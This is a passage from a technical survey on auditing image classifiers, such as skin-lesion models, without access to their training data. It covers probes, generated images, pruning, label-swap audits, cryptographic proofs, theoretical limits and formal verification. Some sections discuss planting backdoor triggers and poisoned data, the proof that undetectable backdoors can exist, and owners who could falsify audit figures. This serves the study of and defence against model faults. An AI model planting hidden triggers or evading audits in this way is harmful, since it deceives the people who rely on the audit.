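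Researchers found that Network Dissection gave very different labels to 60 of the 123 neurons they examined, depending on whether it used images from ADE20k or Pascal. It labelled neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other changes were minor, such as "plant" becoming "potted plant". The researchers suspect the labels differ because the datasets show different things. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

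They also fitted linear probes for 32 concepts on each set. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two probe directions for the same concept were, on average, nearly at right angles (cosine similarity of about 0.08).

The example with two activations shows how this can happen. There, z₁ and z₂ had a correlation of 0.9, ink raised only z₁, and the best probe was proportional to (1, −0.9). If the correlation is −0.9 in a second reference set, the best probe for that set is proportional to (1, 0.9), and its cosine similarity with the first is 0.19/1.81, or 0.10. Each probe has an AUROC of 0.95 on its own set but only 0.65 on the other. An auditor with two reference sets can therefore detect this problem by testing each probe on the set it was not fitted to.

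The difference of class means is (1, 0) in both sets, so it is more stable here. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports a similar result for real networks, where linear probes for "dog" picked up more specific features, such as eyes and snouts, as the number of images grew from 10 to 1,000, while the difference of means hardly changed. But the difference of means still depends on the images chosen to represent the absence of the concept. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept activation vectors* that this choice is rather arbitrary. They also built an attack that manipulates a concept's direction in activation space, and thereby manipulates a popular score for how much the concept contributes to a class.

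Redrawing images from the same collection measures only sampling error. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) relabelled neurons on 100 random resamples of a reference set and reported the smallest group of labels that accounted for at least 95 of the results. This is more informative than a single label, but the method's guarantee assumes that all the images come from one distribution. A neuron could be labelled "pool table" in all 100 resamples of ADE20k and still be labelled "horse" on Pascal. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of a concept's direction is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. If those examples come from the wrong collection, adding more makes the estimated direction more precise but doesn't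 correct it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a reference set that resembles the training data, but an outside auditor often cannot tell whether a set does. Such a set is also useful only for finding out what the classifier learned in training. Measuring the classifier's error rate in use requires images like those it is used on, which may be quite different from the training data.

The labels in a reference set can also mislead by naming objects that the classifier may not use. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many of the labelled objects are harder for models to learn than the scenes they are supposed to explain. One method explained "bathroom" by the presence of a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. The classifier therefore probably doesn't recognise a bathroom by first finding these objects. The experiments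 on neurons and probes covered only one classifier, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

### Generated images

An auditor can also use the classifier to steer an image generator. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, do this without training data or labels:

1. A language model fills in the blanks in a sentence that describes a picture.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes a picture from the sentence.
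3. The audited classifier scores the picture for a chosen class. The gradient of the score shows how to steer the language model towards words that raise it.
4. After many rounds, a model that handles both images and text captions the pictures that the classifier assigned to the class, then describes what they have in common and any biases they suggest.

If the search for "melanoma" kept returning pictures with purple marks, the auditor would have a candidate shortcut without having to think of ink first. The method needs white-box access because the gradient has to pass through the classifier.

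The search can only use words in both the language model's and the generator's vocabularies, so it may miss an artefact with no common name. In a survey of 100 people, DEXTER's pictures did better than an older method's at matching heatmaps of the classifier's attention in meaning and context, but worse in shape, texture and colour. Many known shortcuts in skin images, such as ink and dark corners, are matters of shape and colour.

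The generator also has associations of its own. If it tends to draw a ruler beside a melanoma because many pictures on the web show one, rulers will appear in the results even if the classifier ignores them. To test whether the classifier responds to the ruler, the auditor has to add and remove it while keeping the lesion the same. This can be difficult, as Rahman and colleagues found with pigmentation. Generated pictures also don't give an error rate, because they have no biopsy results and how often a feature appears in them depends on the search rather than on how common it is in any clinic's pictures.

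### Weights alone

In 2020, researchers showed that the weights alone can reveal something about a network's accuracy. The method of Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, starts with the matrix of weights W in each layer. It computes the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of inputs. In trained networks, large eigenvalues are rarer than small ones in a regular way, with a frequency roughly proportional to λ^−α. The researchers' theory predicts that a smaller α means a better model. They combined the L layers into one number:

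α̂ = (1/L) Σₗ αₗ log λmax,ₗ

Here λmax,ₗ is the largest eigenvalue in layer l. Among 19 published ResNet-family networks, those with a lower α̂ tended to have a higher reported accuracy. The rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.89, so α̂ ordered about 19 of every 20 pairs of networks correctly. A simpler measure of the size of the weights had a correlation of 0.79.

*Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained predictors on a collection of 120,000 small image networks whose accuracy was known. Simple statistics of the weights alone explained more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. The predictors could also rank networks trained on a dataset that was not used to train the predictors.

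Weights-only measures are of little use for finding a failure mode, because they compare networks by average accuracy, which conceals failures in subgroups. They could even favour a classifier that relies on a shortcut, because a shortcut raises accuracy on test images that share it. An auditor with a few hundred labelled images can measure accuracy directly, so these measures are more useful as a first check when the auditor has no images. Martin and colleagues found that the average α can help distinguish poorly trained networks from well-trained ones.

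### Weakening shortcuts that no one has seen

If the reference set contains no ink, an auditor can't find a shortcut based on ink, but may still be able to weaken it. Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, start from a small set of images that the classifier gets right, apparently for the right reasons. They keep the activations that these images use and shrink the rest. Each activation aᵢ is multiplied by

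cᵢ = E[aᵢ²]/(E[aᵢ²] + λ)

E[aᵢ²] is the average squared activation over the clean images, and λ is now the pruning strength. With λ = 1, a neuron with an average square of 4 keeps 80% of its activation. A neuron that detects ink might have an average square of only 0.01 on clean images and keep about 1%. Because one neuron can respond to both a valid feature and a shortcut, a second version of the method shrinks directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations on the clean images vary most.

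Linhardt and colleagues tested both versions with 700 clean images per class. In a set of handwritten digits, 70% of the eights used in training had a small mark in the corner. Adding the mark to every test image reduced the original classifier's accuracy by about 30%, and pruning removed almost all of this loss.

The results for skin lesions were weaker. About 1.5% of the ordinary moles in the training set had a coloured patch beside them, and pasting such a patch onto other lesions caused misclassifications. The second version raised accuracy on the patched images by more than 10 percentage points without reducing accuracy on clean ones, but did not remove the effect completely. Retraining the classifier on clean images barely improved its accuracy on patched ones. In a task with photographs of mountain bikes, where the shortcut was a grey frame, no method improved accuracy on the altered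 images.

The main risk is that the method also shrinks valid features that are missing from the clean set. If the set has few images of dark skin or of a rare disease, pruning could make the classifier worse for those patients. Linhardt and colleagues used the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on held-out clean images by no more than 5%, but those images have the same gaps as the rest of the set. They also acknowledge that the right balance between suppressing the shortcut and keeping valid features can't be observed without examples of the shortcut.

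Pruning repairs the classifier under audit by changing it, so it isn't itself a finding, but it could help an auditor find images to examine. If the original and pruned versions classify a new image differently, the original's output probably depends on something that the reference set lacks, and a person can look at the image to see what that might be.

### Numbers that the owner computes

An auditor can't learn much about wrong training labels from any of these substitutes. That takes some information from the training set, and *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an owner can provide it without handing over any images. The paper's label-swap audit uses gradients as well as activations. The gradient here is the rate at which the loss on one training image changes with each weight, and it equals a sum of products of activations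 and error signals.

For image i with label y, the owner computes the gradient gᵢ(y) for certain weights in the last four blocks of the network, each of which is a group of layers. The owner then takes absolute values and divides by their sum:

qᵢ(y) = |gᵢ(y)| / ‖gᵢ(y)‖₁

The result, called the gradient allocation, describes where in the network the image asks for changes but not how large they are. Let μ_c be the average allocation of the images labelled c. The margin measures how much better an image fits label y than any other class:

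mᵢ(y) = cos(qᵢ(y), μ_y) − max_{c≠y} cos(qᵢ(y), μ_c)

The owner finds the other class aᵢ that the image resembles most, recomputes the allocation as if aᵢ were the label, and flags the image if

mᵢ(aᵢ) > mᵢ(yᵢ)

Suppose a picture of a cat is labeled "dog". Its allocation might have a cosine of 0.70 with the average dog and 0.75 with the average cat, a margin of −0.05. With the label changed to "cat", the cosines might be 0.90 with the average cat and 0.65 with the average dog, a margin of 0.25. The second margin is larger, so the audit flags the picture and proposes "cat".

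Dividing by the sum matters because a classifier trained for long enough memorizes its wrong labels. Once it gives a wrong label a probability p close to 1, the loss is too small to distinguish the image from others. Li and colleagues prove that the loss gradient equals −(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the label's logit and a weighted average of the other logits. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.999, the factor 1 − p shrinks from 0.4 to 0.001, but the division cancels this factor and preserves the pattern of the gradient.

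With only two classes, such as melanoma and benign, changing the label only reverses the gradient's sign and changes its size, so the allocation stays the same. The test then just checks whether the image's allocation looks more like those of the other class.

Li and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs that human annotators labeled with ten classes. In the noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After the classifiers had learned 99–100% of the wrong labels, the audit separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.73–0.76 for older scores based on the loss or the size of the gradient.

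The choice of layers made a large difference. Across 11 sets of noisy labels, the audit averaged an AUROC of 0.958 with the four inner blocks but only 0.654 with the classifier head (the output layer). Early in training, the head alone had reached 0.957. Learning the wrong labels changes activations in the final layer more than those in earlier layers, so an auditor who looks only at the final layer of a fully trained classifier may miss most of the evidence.

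The share of images that the audit flags is an estimate of the share of wrong labels. If ρ is the true share, R the fraction of wrong labels that the audit catches and P the fraction of flags that are correct, then

reading = ρR/P

For one classifier trained on the noisiest labels, R was 0.72 and P was 0.97, so the reading was about 29% when 39.4% of the sampled labels were wrong. In other tests on CIFAR-10 with the same type of classifier, the reading was 54–96% of the true rate. The reading works as a lower bound because nearly all the flags are correct, and the audit flagged at most 1.0% of the images in clean training sets. Simply counting the images whose label differs from the classifier's prediction gave 0.6% on the noisiest labels.

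The audit misses most labelling errors between similar classes. On a 100-class version of the dataset, it caught 54% of the errors between unrelated classes but only 28% of those between related ones, such as two kinds of tree. Li and colleagues did not test medical images, where labellers are likely to confuse conditions that look alike. The audit might also miss a mistake that a labeller makes every time. In the tests of systematic errors, at least 60% of the labels in each affected class were still correct.

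For K classes, the owner sends the auditor 2K + 4 numbers per image, plus two totals for each class. With ten classes, that is 24 numbers per image, compared with 3,072 in the original. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the images from these numbers, the results were no closer to the originals than an average picture of the class. The best match among 1,000 candidates was the right image 0.67% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance.

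This protects the owner from the auditor, but Li and colleagues assume that the owner computes the numbers as specified. A dishonest owner could leave out the worst images or make up the results, which makes the numbers less reliable as audit evidence.

A cooperative owner can also retrain the classifier without the flagged images to help show that the wrong labels cause errors. In the experiments, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.5 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images changed it by less than 2 points.

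### Proofs about training

Cryptography offers a way to check an owner's claims without seeing the data. A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes a set of data without revealing it, so that the owner can't change the data later. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly on secret inputs, and reveals nothing else about them. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, combine the two in a system called ZKAudit:

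1. The owner publishes a commitment to each training example.
2. The owner trains the classifier and proves that every update to the weights followed from the committed examples.
3. The owner publishes a commitment to the final weights.
4. The auditor sends a question in the form of a program. The owner runs it on the committed data and weights, then returns the answer with a proof.

The auditor could, for example, send a small ink detector and ask how many melanomas and how many benign moles it flags. The proof guarantees that the owner ran the detector on every committed image, but not that the detector is accurate.

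Proving one training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds for MobileNet v2, a compact image network, depending on the arithmetic's precision. Checking the proof took a hundredth of a second. For a set of 15,557 skin images showing 23 diseases, the arithmetic the proofs require lowered accuracy from 39.0% to 38.5%. Answering a question about the 1,020 training images in a flower dataset cost $108, and an audit that involved training a film recommender twice cost $8,456.

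The time required grows with the size of the training set. At 328 seconds per image, one pass through 120,000 images, roughly the number used to train the classifier in the ink study, would take 456 days on one machine. Training usually takes many passes, but an owner can divide the work among machines.

Proofs of a model's outputs have become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the company Attestable can prove the output of a language model with 31 billion parameters at 53 tokens per second on a single graphics processor. Proofs of training are slower. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a low-compute form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Secure hardware that certifies what it runs is much faster than a proof, but the auditor has to trust its manufacturer.

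Some researchers avoid the cost by not proving the training at all. In the method of Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, the owner commits to the finished model, the auditor then picks test inputs, and the owner proves the model's score on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Because the auditor picks the inputs after the commitment, the owner can't tune the model to them. This helps an auditor who has no access to the weights. One who does can compute the score directly, and the proof adds nothing about the training data. (It could still help to show that the audited model is the one in use.)

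A proof of training also can't show that the data are good. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues warn that ZKAudit does not protect against poisoned data. If an owner commits to images with a planted trigger and false labels, every proof will still be valid. The system also requires the owner to commit to the data and prove each step of the training, so it cannot be used for an existing classifier whose owner kept no record of the training or no longer has the data.

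In principle, with a proof, the label-swap audit would no longer have to rely on the owner's honesty, because the auditor's program can be any computation on the data and weights. The audit needs at least two gradients per image. At ZKAudit's speeds for MobileNet v2, proving those gradients for 5,000 images would take 5 to 38 days on one machine, compared with 14 to 27 seconds for the audit without proofs.

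### Which substitute helps with which failure

The table covers each substitute used on its own. The entries for proofs assume that the owner committed to the data before training.

| Substitute | Shortcut | Hidden subgroup | Planted trigger | Distribution shift | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference set | Can test a suspected shortcut if the set contains it | Can find a group with enough labelled examples | Unlikely to contain the trigger | Shows a difference from the auditor's images, not from the training data | Shows disagreement with better labels, but not the cause |
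| Generated images | Suggest candidates | Suggest candidates, but give no error rates | Unlikely to reproduce a pattern that is hard to put into words | No baseline | No help |
| Weights-only quality measures | No help | No help | No help | No help | No help |
| Pruning with clean images | Weakens some unseen shortcuts | May make errors worse for groups missing from the clean images | Weakened a simple corner mark, but not tested against an attacker | No help | No help |
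| Label-swap audit | No help | No help | Might flag trigger images with false labels, but not tested | No help | Gives a lower bound, but misses many confusions between similar classes |
| Proof of training | Can count a feature that a program can detect | Can count members of a group that a program can identify | Can search for a known pattern | Can compare the training data with current images | Can prove that the owner used the labels, not that they are right |

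## What mathematics says inspection can and cannot prove

An auditor can put an upper limit on a classifier's error rate without looking inside it, by testing it on a random sample of the inputs it receives in use. If the error rate is p, the chance that the classifier gets all of 300 random cases right is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1% this is 4.9%, so an auditor who sees no errors in 300 cases can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. The calculation requires random cases, correct labels and a classifier that doesn't change, but it assumes nothing about how the classifier works.

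### Finding a fault and measuring its rate

Suppose a hidden subgroup makes up 2% of cases, and the classifier errs on 40% of the subgroup and on nothing else. The subgroup then contributes 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8 percentage points of error, which is below the 1% bound. A sample of 300 cases will contain about six members of the subgroup and two or three errors, and has a 9% chance of containing no errors. Even if the auditor saw two errors and knew which six cases formed the subgroup, the 95% confidence interval for the subgroup's error rate would run from about 10% to 70%.

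Activations can reduce the number of labels an auditor needs. If the auditor finds a cluster of similar activations in which half the cases belong to the subgroup, labeling 100 random cases from the cluster will yield about 50 subgroup members, about 20 of them misclassified. The interval for the subgroup's error rate then narrows to about 28–54%. Finding 50 members by labeling random cases without the cluster would take about 2,500 labels, 25 times as many.

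As with inked lesions, how much the cluster's 20% error rate adds to a clinic's overall error rate depends on how common the cluster is there. It adds 0.8 percentage points if the cluster makes up 4% of the clinic's cases, but only 0.2 points if it makes up 1%. To estimate that share, the auditor needs a random sample of images from the clinic, runs them through the classifier and counts how many fall in the cluster. These images don't need diagnoses. Inspection therefore reduces the number of labels the auditor needs, but measuring errors outside the cluster still requires a labelled random sample.

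### Checking explanations from outside

An owner who keeps the weights secret may instead offer an explanation with each decision. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies how many decisions an auditor must see to check such explanations. It treats an explanation as a region around an input, plus a simple rule that should match the classifier inside that region. For example, the rule for one mole might be that any small lesion of even colour is classified as benign. The auditor receives n random inputs with their answers and explanations, and tries to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the rule disagrees with the classifier on more than a set share of the inputs in its region.

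The difficulty depends on the locality λ, the share of all inputs that fall in the smallest region. To check a rule, the auditor needs several inputs from the same region, and a region that holds one input in a million will rarely supply them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for every auditor there is some classifier and some set of explanations for which the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 whenever

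n ≤ 1/(2592 λ^(1−8ε))

ε is the larger of two error tolerances. The theorem assumes that ε is below 1/48, the acceptable share of disagreement is below 1/3, λ is very small compared with the tolerances, and the data meet a mild technical condition. If ε is 0.01 and λ is one in a billion, 73,000 inputs are too few.

Regions can easily be that small. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions. A linear rule that applies within a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of the inputs in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With 20 dimensions, that is less than one input in a billion, and a small photograph has 150,528 dimensions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that popular explanations of image classifiers apply to regions just as small, though they did not measure this.

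The theorem is about the worst case. The paper also proves that if the regions are reasonably large, an auditor can succeed with a number of inputs roughly proportional to 1/λ. For other cases, it suggests that the only way forward is a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the full model or the training data. The paper says this could overcome the limit but leaves open which kinds of access would do so. An auditor with the weights can at least compute explanations independently and test a rule on any number of artificial inputs from its region. The weights don't show which of those inputs resemble real ones, so the auditor still needs a reference set.

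Choosing the inputs can also help a lot. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) counted the queries an auditor needs to find out whether a classifier is sensitive to a feature, meaning that changing that feature alone sometimes changes the answer. The simplest method is to submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. If the answer changes in 1% of such pairs, 299 pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one change, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 cases.

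For a linear classifier, one query is enough to show whether the classifier uses ink if the owner returns a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets a different answer. Suppose the logit is 2 × pigment + 1 × ink − 3. For a lesion with a pigment value of 1 and no ink, the nearest point on the boundary between the classes has a pigment value of 1.4 and an ink value of 0.2. The changes, 0.4 and 0.2, are in the same ratio as the weights. If the classifier ignored ink, the counterfactual would have the same ink value as the original lesion.

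Other explanations help less. An anchor is a box around the input within which the answer stays the same. In the worst case, anchors don't reduce the number of queries, because an owner can truthfully return boxes that reveal no more than the answer does. In an experiment on income data, however, typical anchors cut the number of queries by more than half. For a decision tree, the owner can return the path of questions that led to the answer. The worst-case number of queries then grows with the size of the tree, but the average can be much lower than with random testing. For one tree with 1,030 nodes, trained on credit data, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

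These counts don't carry over to neural classifiers, which are neither linear nor trees. Their output layer is linear in the last activations, but an auditor with the weights can read that layer directly and doesn't need counterfactuals.

The guarantees also assume a truthful owner. If all the answers come from a different model, the auditor can't tell, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party run the model. If only the explanations are false, checking them can take more samples than testing without them. Under Yadav and colleagues' bound, verifying an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point takes about 18,400 samples at 95% confidence, far more than the 299 pairs that random testing needs. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) uses the owner's interest in passing the audit. An owner who helps prove the result can make the audit much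 more efficient, but the method assumes that synthetic test inputs accurately mimic real ones.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

An auditor who has the weights can look for the mechanism behind a behaviour. A common approach is to find a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole, and then work out what each of its neurons does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this leads to a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could try every possible circuit.

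An initial search found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 valid interpretations in terms of logic gates, for a total of 45,543 explanations. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and tested which parts of the network might implement them. It found 159 perfect matches, in which changing an algorithm's intermediate value and changing the corresponding activations always had the same effect on the output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, so the test could not show which one the network used.

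The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

This evidence comes from enumeration, not from a theorem about all networks. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons they assign the same algorithm to, and they acknowledge that large models may behave differently from toy ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits in language models appear often when the model is uncertain of its answer and less often when it is confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measures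 how much the findings depend on the analyst's choices.

Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always leave a single explanation. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two neurons, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Either neuron alone accounts for every output. The auditor can resolve this by altering activations. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which an explanation that includes only B would not predict. Without such a test, the auditor should report that either neuron is sufficient, rather than picking one.

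Altering activations has limits too, because the auditor must decide how the steps of an algorithm correspond to activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated, it can match any algorithm to any network. They make five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for digital images.
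- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer can produce every output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

In one experiment, an algorithm for a simple language task perfectly matched language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Such misleading matches do not arise if the correspondence between the algorithm and the network's activations has to be linear. An auditor should therefore choose a simple form of correspondence before searching for a match, and repeat the search on an untrained network as a control.

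Activation patching also needs assumptions before it can support a claim about mechanism. *Position* (2026) lists three. The patched neurons must account for every route by which the effect reaches the output, the patch must not switch on routes that are normally inactive, and the measured output must reflect the property of interest. An auditor who patches in ink activations and sees the melanoma logit rise has good evidence of an effect, but other neurons may also carry it.

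These results generally weaken claims about mechanism more than the claim that a model uses a feature. If adding ink to a photograph raises the melanoma logit by 1, any correct explanation has to account for that rise, whichever neurons it involves.

### Proofs that use the activations

A search that finds no fault does not prove that there is none. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a fault that no efficient inspection will find, even one with access to the weights. To rule out a fault, an auditor needs a proof that covers every input in some region. Such proofs take so much computation that they are limited to small networks or small regions.

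Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs of this kind to check circuits in small image classifiers. They gave the same input to the full network and a copy of the circuit, then ran a verifier, a program that either finds a counterexample or proves that none exists. The verifier checked whether the network's and circuit's logits stayed close under every small change to the pixels. Of the circuits found in the usual way, by testing sample images, only 9.5–46.5% passed, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier all passed and were only slightly larger, but each took 3 to 50 minutes to find instead of less than a second. A circuit that agrees with the classifier on all of an auditor's images may therefore disagree with it on nearly identical ones.

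Prophecy, a tool described by Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, looks for rules of the form "if these activations lie in these ranges, the output is class c". It works in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on many images and record the activations of one layer.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the output from the activations. Each path through the tree that leads to a single output becomes a rule.
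3. Measure how often each rule holds on images kept back from the fitting, and try to prove the best-supported rule for a class with a verifier.

The proof covers only some of the images that fit the rule. The tool takes the training images that fit the rule and finds the lowest and highest value of each pixel and each activation among them. The verifier then searches for a counterexample within those limits. If an image fits the rule but has even one pixel outside these limits, the proof does not cover it, and the only evidence for such images is the rule's record on held-out data. An outside auditor without the training data would have to compute the limits from a reference set, so the proof would cover a region defined by the auditor's own images.

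Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The verifier took 15 seconds to prove a rule for the digit 5 that 4,332 training images supported. But that rule concerns the last layer, which has one neuron for each digit, so it reveals little about how the classifier recognises a 5. The verifier spent 20 minutes on a rule for the digit 2 in the previous layer, which has 32 neurons. It proved that the classifier would not answer with any digit from 4 to 9 when the rule applied, but ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3. On held-out images, the rule was right 94.7% of the time.

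The same tool can search for rules that predict mistakes, which are more useful to an auditor. One such rule fitted 54 training images. In a test on held-out images, 80% of the images it flagged were mistakes, and it caught 30% of all mistakes. These figures are sample estimates, not proofs. A similar rule for CLIP, tested on photographs of cars and trucks, was much weaker. 36% of the images it flagged were mistakes, and it caught 8% of all mistakes.

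Understanding a model's mechanism can also reduce the computation needed to prove a bound on its accuracy. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Running a model on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models.

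The researchers studied the models' parameters and found that the models give far more weight to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copy the number with the most weight to the output. They also proved that if a model is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it is right on more complicated ones. These facts let them prove, in about 34 million operations, that average accuracy is at least 95.3%. Relying on more of their explanation reduced the computation to about 2 million operations but lowered the proven minimum to 70.2%.

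The models' true accuracy was the same throughout, so the lower figures reflect gaps in the researchers' understanding. Wherever they could not say exactly what a part of the model does, they had to assume the worst case in the proof. Small worst-case errors in several parts can add up to a useless bound, even if the actual errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues consider this a key obstacle to applying the method to larger models. The models they studied had a single layer and lacked components found in most transformers.

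The method could still help an auditor choose between rival explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method can assess any explanation of a mechanism, however it was produced, because a more faithful explanation leads to a tighter bound or a shorter proof.

Size is one obstacle to proving an accuracy bound for a medical classifier. Another is that the bound needs a precise description of the inputs. Four random whole numbers are easy to describe, but nobody has a formula for the photographs that patients bring to a clinic. The bound is also an average. A proof of 95.3% accuracy leaves 4.7% of inputs unaccounted for, so the classifier could fail on every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of cases.

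## Experiments in which the right answer is known

An auditor who reports a shortcut in a deployed classifier usually has no known answer to check the report against. Researchers avoid this problem by building classifiers with faults they chose, then asking people or programs to inspect them for those faults. The hit rate is the share of faulty classifiers in which the inspector finds the fault, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound classifiers in which the inspector reports one.

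An auditor needs to know a test's true positive rate and its false positive rate. Suppose that 1% of classifiers contain a planted trigger, and that a test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 classifiers, the test flags 90 that have a trigger and 990 that don't, so 11 of every 12 flags are wrong.

The results also depend on what the auditor knows in advance. An auditor can collect inked images and test for ink only after thinking of it as a possibility, and many experiments make that step easier than it would be in practice.

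### Shortcuts that the inspector does not suspect

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three shortcuts in image classifiers: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background. In one task, estimating bone age from hand X-rays, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if, when they added the shortcut to images from other classes, it assigned more than 85% of them to the class linked to the shortcut, and as sound if it assigned fewer than 10% to that class.

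The experiments covered three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that most affect an output. A concept test called TCAV measures how sensitive a class's logit is to changes along a concept's direction in activation space. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on an answer, so an auditor without the training data can't use them.

The table shows how closely four types of heatmap matched the position of the tag in tagged images. The first number in each pair is for a model that relied on the tag and the second is for a model that ignored it. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005.

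| Heatmap | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag nearly as strongly in the sound models as in the faulty ones. For dog breeds, the gradient heatmap matched the tag slightly better when the model did not use it. A bright tag on a heatmap therefore gives an auditor little evidence that the model uses the tag.

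Heatmaps cannot highlight a tag if the auditor's images contain none. On such images, the faulty and sound models' heatmaps were only weakly similar for three of the four methods, with similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42. Someone with both models might have noticed a difference, but an auditor normally has only one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could conclusively reveal a shortcut that the user did not already know about.

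TCAV did better when the researchers tested for the right concept. It distinguished the faulty models from the sound ones for the tag and the stripes but not for the blur, and it raised no false alarms. When they tested only clinical concepts, a model that relied on the tag looked no different from a sound one.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts.

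| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

By median rating, only the participants who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. But the warning also lowered the median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 among participants who saw no explanation.

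*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggests, more optimistically, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation for this purpose. But a person still has to recognise any signs of a fault that an explanation contains, and the participants who were given no warning did not reliably do so.

### Rediscovering planted triggers

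Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Four were small patches, such as a smiley face, and four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects. For example, a fork in the picture could make the model output "cicada".

The first experiment tested 16 heatmap methods on images that contained a patch. An outside auditor probably wouldn't have such images, but even with them, most of the methods struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

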